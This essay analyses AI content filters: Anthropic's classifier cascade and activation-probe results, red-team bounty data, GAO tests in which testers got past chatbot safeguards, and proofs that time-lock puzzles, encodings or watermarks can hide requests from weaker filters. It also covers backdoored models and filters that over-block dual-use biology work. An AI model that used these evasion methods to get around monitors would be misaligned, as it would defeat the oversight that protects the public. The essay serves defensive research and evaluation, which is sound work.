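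The exchange classifier scores the prompt before the model answers, then scores the prompt and the growing answer together every few tokens. A substitute word in the answer is easier to recognize if the classifier has also read the instruction to use it. A scattered request becomes easier to detect once the model starts assembling it, because the result often resembles the codes that the classifier has learned to block. The researchers took an existing input classifier, built from Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it the answers as well, which required no special training.

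The new system also read answers with a larger model than the older one did, which made it about 50% more expensive. Some of any improvement may therefore come from the larger model rather than the added context. The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

### Reducing the cost with two stages

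The two-stage cascade reduced this cost. Its first-stage classifier cost about a third as much to run as the larger second-stage one, and it passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

or 43% of the cost of sending everything to the larger classifier. The screening accounts for about 77% of that total, so the best way to save more was to find a cheaper first stage. Activation probes were the obvious choice, because the guarded model has already done most of the computation.

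A cascade can also miss attacks that its second stage would easily have caught, because an exchange that scores too low in the first stage never reaches the second. The whole system therefore can't catch more attacks than its first stage flags.

### A probe with smoothed scores

The probe gives each token t the score

z_t = w · ψ_t + b

where ψ_t is a list of the model's activations at that token, and w and b are learned. A positive score means that the probe considers the exchange more likely harmful than not. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

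Single tokens can produce misleading scores, so the training uses an average over the latest 16:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 10. The average is about −3.1, so the probe doesn't flag the exchange. If eight tokens score −4 and eight score 6, the average is 1 and the probe flags it. In use, the system instead keeps a running average weighted toward recent tokens, because it then has to store only one number between tokens.

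Training is also difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one may later become harmful. If the two are equally common, ordinary training pushes the score for the shared paragraph toward a 50% probability of harm. The researchers avoided this by weighting the error at each token in proportion to exp(z̄_t), where z̄_t is the token's average score. A token with an average score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with −3, so the probe can score the shared paragraph as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the weighting puts most of the penalty on any token that the probe confidently scores as harmful, which is useful because a single false alarm can interrupt an answer.

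The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, none from people whose attempts were in the training data. They set each classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Attacks got past the best probe about 1.4% of the time. It did better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the larger one, built from Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The attacks had been recorded earlier, so nobody was adapting them to the probe.

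A linear probe would be very easy to defeat in feature space. The smallest change to the activations that brings a score of z down to zero is

δ = −(z / ‖w‖²) w

and anyone who knew w could calculate it immediately. But users can only send text, so the probe's protection depends on how hard it is to find text that gets a low score and still draws a useful answer. Lowering the score is certain to damage the answer only if the probe reads a conserved feature, and it is still unknown whether it does.

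### Combining the probe and the classifier

In the final system, a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 judges the exchanges that the probe passes on, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Suppose the system runs the classifier only when the probe's score is above −2, and blocks an exchange when the final score is above 0. If a disguised request scores −1 on the probe and 4 on the classifier, the final score is 1.25 and the system blocks it, although the probe alone would have let it through. If the request had scored −3 on the probe, the classifier would not have run.

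Combining scores helps most when the two parts make different mistakes. On the recorded attacks, the larger classifier's scores agreed less with the probe's than with the small classifier's, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. The probe and the larger classifier together did substantially better than either alone. The researchers chose the weights for combining the scores using the same attacks they used to measure success, which usually inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

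The probe forwarded about 5.5% of real traffic. Because the probe itself uses almost no compute, average compute fell to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the cascade's 0.43.

### What the red-teamers found

For each system, participants tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. Cunningham and colleagues called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if, for at least six of the questions, it produced answers that scored at least half as high for detail as an unrestricted model's. The table shows their results, with the older design's compute use set at 100.

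| System | Vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Real traffic flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

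The rates fall as the filters read more, which is consistent with the argument for reading the whole exchange, but they are based on very few vulnerabilities. If the exchange classifier were no harder to attack than the older design, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to it about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Both calculations assume that the vulnerabilities were independent and the attackers equally skilled, but the rewards and half of the questions changed between tests.

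The table is not good evidence that the final system is more robust than the cascade. At the cascade's rate, red-teamers would be expected to find between one and two vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they found one in the final system. The final system clearly achieved a similar result with about an eighth of the compute.

Four attacks on the older design got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. The people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. Only one attack reached that level against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. No attack in the bounty program reached it against the cascade, or against the final system in more than 1,700 hours of attempts.

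But according to a footnote to the cascade results, experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty program can therefore miss attacks that more skilled or better-equipped people would find. A few months after the final system's test, an automated attack evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers on most harmful test prompts, as Zhu and colleagues reported. The number of vulnerabilities per query is also a poor guide to the danger from automation. One person sending 100 queries a day would need more than five years to send 198,000, but a program could send them much sooner if the developer didn't block the account.

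The drop in flagged traffic from 0.38% to 0.05% also exaggerates the progress, because the higher figure comes from the 2025 system, which used different models and rules. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design flagged 0.073%, so the fair comparison is a reduction of about a third. The final system flagged more traffic than either the exchange classifier or the cascade. Its figure comes from a month of scoring real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any.

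### Deployed filters in 2026

Anthropic now depends on filters to offer its most capable model to the public. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to make the model available to everyone as Fable, while organizations have to apply for access to the same model as Mythos.

The filters affect what ordinary users can get. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the weaker Opus 4.8, because the filters detected the tasks and passed them to Opus 4.8. This is good evidence that the filters catch plain requests, but little evidence of how well they catch disguised ones.

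Evidence about disguised requests is more mixed. Anthropic says that more than 1,000 hours of outside attacks before the June launch produced no universal jailbreak. Soon after the launch, someone claimed to have jailbroken the model, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic did not consider it a real jailbreak. Such claims are hard to judge from outside, partly because a harmful-looking answer may have come from the weaker model that takes over when a filter fires.

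After Amazon researchers found the bypass, Anthropic added a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. This figure doesn't show how the classifier would handle a new technique, since malware detectors can also become very resistant to an attack they have trained on. In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

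This caution inconveniences legitimate users. The Interconnects newsletter post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the filters quite sensitive and potentially frustrating. It quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to the weaker model, so up to 5% did. That upper limit is far above the 0.05% in the January study, but a session can contain many requests, and Fable's filters cover more subjects. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that even after the August update to the biology filter, Fable 5 still barred dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.1 caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though its filters still fired more readily than those of Opus 5.

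SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity organization tested an OpenAI model with different safeguards, which separated the effect of filters from that of refusal training. An early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when the biology classifiers were switched off. Every version with the full safeguards refused all of these requests. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all even without the classifiers.

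The classifiers had therefore been blocking requests that the model itself failed to refuse, so users of the complete system would not have noticed the weakness. If someone had bypassed the classifiers, the early version would have done little to stop them. However, the result covers only one set of requests and doesn't measure what a determined attacker could achieve by rewording them.

### The US government's covert tests

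The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released that November, reports that all four provided information that could help someone plan an attack. Two did so for a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two for an attack on the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours. The testers triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, deleted content and suspended accounts, but got around them each time.

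GAO also checked whether the information was usable, which few jailbreak studies do. After doing their own research and surveillance and interviewing experts, its staff concluded that the information was sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, so by this standard getting past the safeguards had not ruined the answers. According to GAO, none of the information was new, but the chatbots combined it into plans within hours, when doing so would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

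These tests don't show that classifiers like those in Cunningham and colleagues' study failed, because those classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and neither of GAO's scenarios involved such weapons. A filter that reads the answer and the activations still misses subjects its training didn't cover. The tests also took place before Fable 5 launched, and GAO did not say which results came from which chatbot. The companies generally said they would keep improving their safeguards.

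OpenAI's response suggests another reason why a filter might miss such a plan. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the tests and judged that only three fell short of its current policy. GAO considered the information as a whole and found it sufficient for an attack. The two judgments are compatible if most of the responses were acceptable individually but useful together, or OpenAI may have applied a more lenient standard. Experts could find out by rating each response separately and then rating the complete conversation. If the conversation were much more dangerous than its parts, filters would have to judge it as a whole, not just read each exchange more closely.

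## What proofs say about the limits of filtering

Tests like GAO's can show that a particular filter failed, but not that a better one would fail too. Some researchers have instead tried to prove that certain failures are unavoidable. The classic proof, published in 1984 and about computer viruses, and the most ambitious recent one, about filters on language models, both rule out less than their headline claims suggest.

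### Why no program detects every virus

*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) shows that no detector can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus, meaning a program that infects other programs. If a perfect detector, D, existed, someone could write a program that runs D on itself and then does the opposite of what D reports. The program would infect nothing if D reported a virus and would infect other programs if D reported no virus, so D would be wrong either way.

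The proof shows that every detector makes some mistake, however much time it has, but Evans points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a detector could still be right nearly all the time. The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle one could run a program until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. But even 16 kilobytes of memory allow 2^131,072 states, so this method is useless in practice.

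Defenders can also settle for an easier problem. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and misses in exchange for catching many viruses. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) replaces exact detection with a form of risk assessment that an algorithm can carry out for a large class of program behaviors. Cohen noted that defenders can build a detector for any particular virus, but attackers can write a virus that evades whatever detector is in use, and antivirus companies and malware authors have roughly followed this pattern since.

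### From programs to text

Language models can read and write programs, so a filter that must judge what a program in a message would do faces Cohen's problem. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that undecidability does not strictly apply to messages of limited length, but they also proved a second result that covers such messages.

Suppose a filter permits the answer p and forbids the answer q, and the user might know any reversible code. Some code turns q into p, so the filter can't distinguish a model that wrote p from one that wrote q and encoded it. If the filter must forbid everything that the user could decode into forbidden text, it must also forbid p. The same reasoning applies to every answer, so the filter has to permit everything or forbid everything.

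The proof's weak point is that it allows any reversible code. A code designed to turn a weather report into dangerous instructions would have to contain the instructions, so anyone who had the code would not need the model. Glukhov and colleagues expect real attackers to use general methods such as encryption. But encrypted text usually looks like gibberish, which a filter can refuse.

A statistical argument followed in 2024. Su and colleagues studied a model's trained refusals, not filters. As noted earlier, their theory lets the attacker change a request's wording but not its concept, where the harm lies. They also assumed that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without eliminating them, and that rewording can shift the model's probabilities for its n possible answers by up to a distance ε. Under these assumptions, the chance that a jailbreak exists is at least

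1 − γ × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a depends mainly on how many of the possible answers are harmful. The factor γ measures how heavily training has concentrated the model's behavior in the safest region. With n = 10,001, ε = 0.05 and a = −2, the bound is 99.9% if γ is 1. If γ is 1,000, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

Su and colleagues' conclusion that jailbreaks are unavoidable depends on how well safety training works, because that training tries to make γ large. Their change to the training reduced the average success rate of attacks from 42.0% to 37.0% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another.

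The main assumption in these proofs, that the attacker never changes the concept, helps filters, because a filter that recognizes the concept will catch every rewording. A proof that filters fail must also show that the attacker can hide the concept.

### A harmless prompt with a puzzle inside

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives such a proof for prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers introduced in 1996 to keep messages unreadable until a later time. These puzzles are quick to make but slow to solve, and using many computers at once doesn't speed up the solution.

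The standard version starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Take r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77. Ten squarings lead to 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can instead divide the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and keep the remainder, 4. Since 2^4 = 16, that person has the solution almost at once. With very large primes and a very large t, the difference in effort is enormous. Nobody has proved that solvers have no other shortcut, but cryptographers have long relied on the assumption.

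Cohen had suggested using the same kind of gap for defense. To protect a login program from a malicious compiler, he proposed rewriting the program so thoroughly that the compiler could not recognize it in the time available.

Ball and colleagues prove a result that favors the attacker. People can phrase a harmless request in many ways, and a program that imitates them picks among the phrasings at random. In the proof, the attacker replaces these random choices with an encrypted harmful request and a puzzle whose solution is the key. The choices still look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the prompt reads like any other harmless one. The researchers then define a model that can recover the choices from the wording, solve the puzzle and answer the hidden request. On ordinary prompts, this model almost always behaves like the model it was based on.

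For any filter F that takes far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1,

|P(F flags a disguised prompt) − P(F flags a harmless prompt)| is close to 0

and gets closer as the numbers in the puzzle grow. (This ε has nothing to do with the distance in the statistical argument.) A filter that flags 0.1% of harmless prompts will therefore flag only about 0.1% of the disguised ones.

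This result is much worse for the defender than Cohen's in one way. Cohen's theorem allows for a detector that rarely errs, but this filter misses nearly every attack, and the attacker can easily produce more. However, this result is narrower, because it applies only to models with the special ability that the proof gives them, whereas Cohen's applies to every virus detector.

The condition on F is also stricter than requiring it to be smaller than the model. If a filter always used 1% of the model's computing time, that time would grow in proportion to t and eventually exceed t^ε, so the theorem would not cover it. The puzzle has to be solved one step at a time, so whether a filter can solve it depends on how many steps it can take in a row, not how many parameters it has. A small filter that could run for as long as the model might be able to solve the puzzle too.

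### Answers, shared keys and rewritten prompts

The table lists several related results from the paper. In it, a filter is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

| What the filter does | Cryptographic assumption | Filters ruled out | What else the proof needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model | A model that finds and solves the puzzle |
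| Blocks prompts | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | All efficient ones | A model that shares a secret key with the attacker |
| Blocks prompts | Public-key encryption exists | All efficient ones | A model that publishes a key for attackers to use |
| Blocks answers | Time-lock puzzles exist | All efficient ones, even if slower than the model | Harm that takes extremely long to recognize |
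| Rewrites prompts | A watermark exists that survives the filter's edits | All efficient ones limited to those edits | A model that shares a secret key with the attacker |

The results with keys require a model that cooperates with the attacker, perhaps because someone tampered with it. They matter to anyone guarding a model that came from an untrusted supplier, but much less to a company guarding a model it trained itself.

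For answers, the proof hides the puzzle in the model's output and defines an answer as harmful if the hidden message is harmful. This definition represents consequences that appear only when someone acts on the answer. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain kinds of clients. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 paper, restates the result in a general framework. Its version makes clear that the proof replaces both the model and the standard of harm.

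Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognize. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested such a case, using a filter that compared each answer with a list of known secrets. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks, while every other defense eventually failed. This result is not a guarantee, because a text comparison could still miss a secret that the model had encoded. Dangerous instructions are harder to recognize than a known password, but easier to recognize than the harm in a subtle business plan. A non-expert who needs instructions in plain language can't easily use an answer that a capable filter can't read, unless a computer can decode it afterward.

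Here the defender must preserve meaning, because a filter that rewrites prompts has to keep the meaning of harmless ones. The proof uses a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a text that only someone with the key can detect. If the pattern survives every edit the filter is allowed to make, a model with the key can treat it as a signal to give a harmful answer. The filter must then reject the prompt or let the signal through. No known watermark survives all possible edits, so a filter that rewrote more freely might remove it, but would also be more likely to change what an honest user meant. Similarly, Cohen's theorem does not rule out altering suspicious programs as a defense. Evans describes making a program write to temporary copies of files, which stops it from infecting the real ones but also stops useful programs from saving their work.

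### Whether a contrived model matters

Nobody has shown that a real model can read requests hidden in the way the proof describes. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) state that the theorem does not show that any given deployed model is vulnerable to jailbreaks. The proof starts with an honest model and builds a malicious one around it. This result is much narrower than the headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) suggests.

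Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) give the best reply in the conference version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. They argue that an outsider who can't inspect a model needs a filter that works whatever is inside it, so a single counterexample is enough. This is convincing for a regulator or customer who must rely on a filter alone, but less so for a developer, who knows how the model was trained and can test whether it has unusual abilities.

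They also point out that flaws that looked artificial have led to real attacks before. In 2016, for example, thieves used a seemingly contrived weakness in programs on the Ethereum network to steal more than $60 million. Such examples show that dismissing a theoretical flaw is risky, but we can't tell from them how often one becomes practical.

Experiments with simpler disguises provide more direct evidence. Quanta Magazine describes a follow-up study by Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues, who encoded requests so that several commercial models could decode them but their filters could not. Ball and colleagues ran a similar test on two older guard models, using 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the prompts as written and between 66% and 88% when encoded. ShieldGemma let through 79% as written and between 78% and 92% when encoded.

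These experiments confirm that a filter can fail to decode text that a stronger model can decode, but they don't test the theorem. The guards had more than enough computing power to undo the simple codes and failed because they hadn't learned how. A developer can fix that with training, but no amount of training would let a filter solve a time-lock puzzle without enough time.

*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) stretches the theory further by comparing the proof's hidden prompts to requests that change the framing but still state the task openly. A filter may misclassify such a request, but no cryptography hides the task from it. Such failures are therefore evidence about the quality of current filters rather than the limits of filtering in principle.

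### Refusing what the filter cannot read

A filter can refuse an input when its training data leave the right label uncertain. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a 2020 defense by Goldwasser (one of Ball's coauthors) and others, which lets a classifier abstain. For each new input, the system looks for two classifiers that both fit all the training data but disagree about that input. If it finds such a pair, it abstains. If it finds none, its answer must be right, provided the correct rule is among the classifiers it considered.

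The drawback is false alarms, in which the system abstains on ordinary inputs. The lecture notes sketch a proof that these stay rare given enough training data. The sketch relies on the fact that any two classifiers that fit the data will agree about most inputs. But for almost every new input, there might still be two classifiers that fit the data and disagree about it, and the system would then refuse nearly everything it had not seen before.

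A content filter could use a cruder rule and refuse any message it can't decode. If 1% of harmless messages contained something the filter couldn't read, such as an unusual language, compressed data or a puzzle, the rule would block that 1%. That is 20 times the share of real traffic that Anthropic's final system flagged. Glukhov and colleagues describe the strictest version, which allows only inputs or outputs from a list approved in advance. This might suit a company's help desk, but it would remove most of what makes a language model useful.

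The theorem still holds against this defense because its disguised prompts are readable. A filter that refuses gibberish lets them through, and a filter that refuses them must refuse harmless prompts about as often. In practice, the coded requests people have used tend to look strange, and a filter can learn to treat that strangeness as a warning sign, as Anthropic's classifiers do. Refusing unreadable input is therefore reasonable where mistakes have very serious consequences and few honest users send coded text, though it does not stop requests that are readable but misleading.

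### Filters with access to the model

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model or, in their phrase, that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They apply this to a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to guard powerful AI agents with a separate AI that explains the world but pursues no goals. The theorem applies if the guard is weaker than the agent, and if the guard is equally capable, Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would still use the untrusted agent.

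A developer might trust a system to judge requests without wanting it to carry them out. The theorem about prompts doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model it protects, but Marinov and Fitzgerald warn that attackers might design inputs to fool such a filter.

The 2026 version goes further and concludes that filtering needs both computing resources comparable to the model's and access to its internals. For prompts, the proof supports only a weaker claim. It rules out filters that are both outside the model and much weaker than it, so it doesn't apply to a filter that meets only one of those conditions. Anthropic's activation probe uses little compute, but it reads the model's internals, so the proof doesn't rule it out. In the proof, the model must recover the hidden request before answering it, so a probe that kept reading during the answer might detect the request.

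*NeuroFilter* (2026) offers some support. It used probes to detect attempts to extract private information from AI agents, and on one benchmark they were close to 100% accurate in most layers of three open models. The probes still worked when the attacker asked the agent to encode its replies, the situation in which Glukhov and colleagues proved that a filter on answers must fail. But the code hid only the replies, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether probes can detect a request that the model itself has to decode.

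A defense can also fail where the theorem doesn't apply. SoS-VO's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* summarizes earlier work in which computer scientists showed how to plant a backdoor, a secret way to control a model's behavior. Detecting this backdoor is as hard as breaking strong encryption. The result concerns fairly simple models, but it suggests that inspecting a model may not be enough if someone untrustworthy trained it.

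A developer who controlled the training has less reason to worry about a planted backdoor than about whether a probe recognizes a request that the model has just decoded. Researchers could test this safely by treating a harmless subject, such as cooking, as forbidden and teaching a model to find and answer hidden requests about it. They would then check whether a probe trained only on plain requests about cooking also responds when the model decodes a hidden one.
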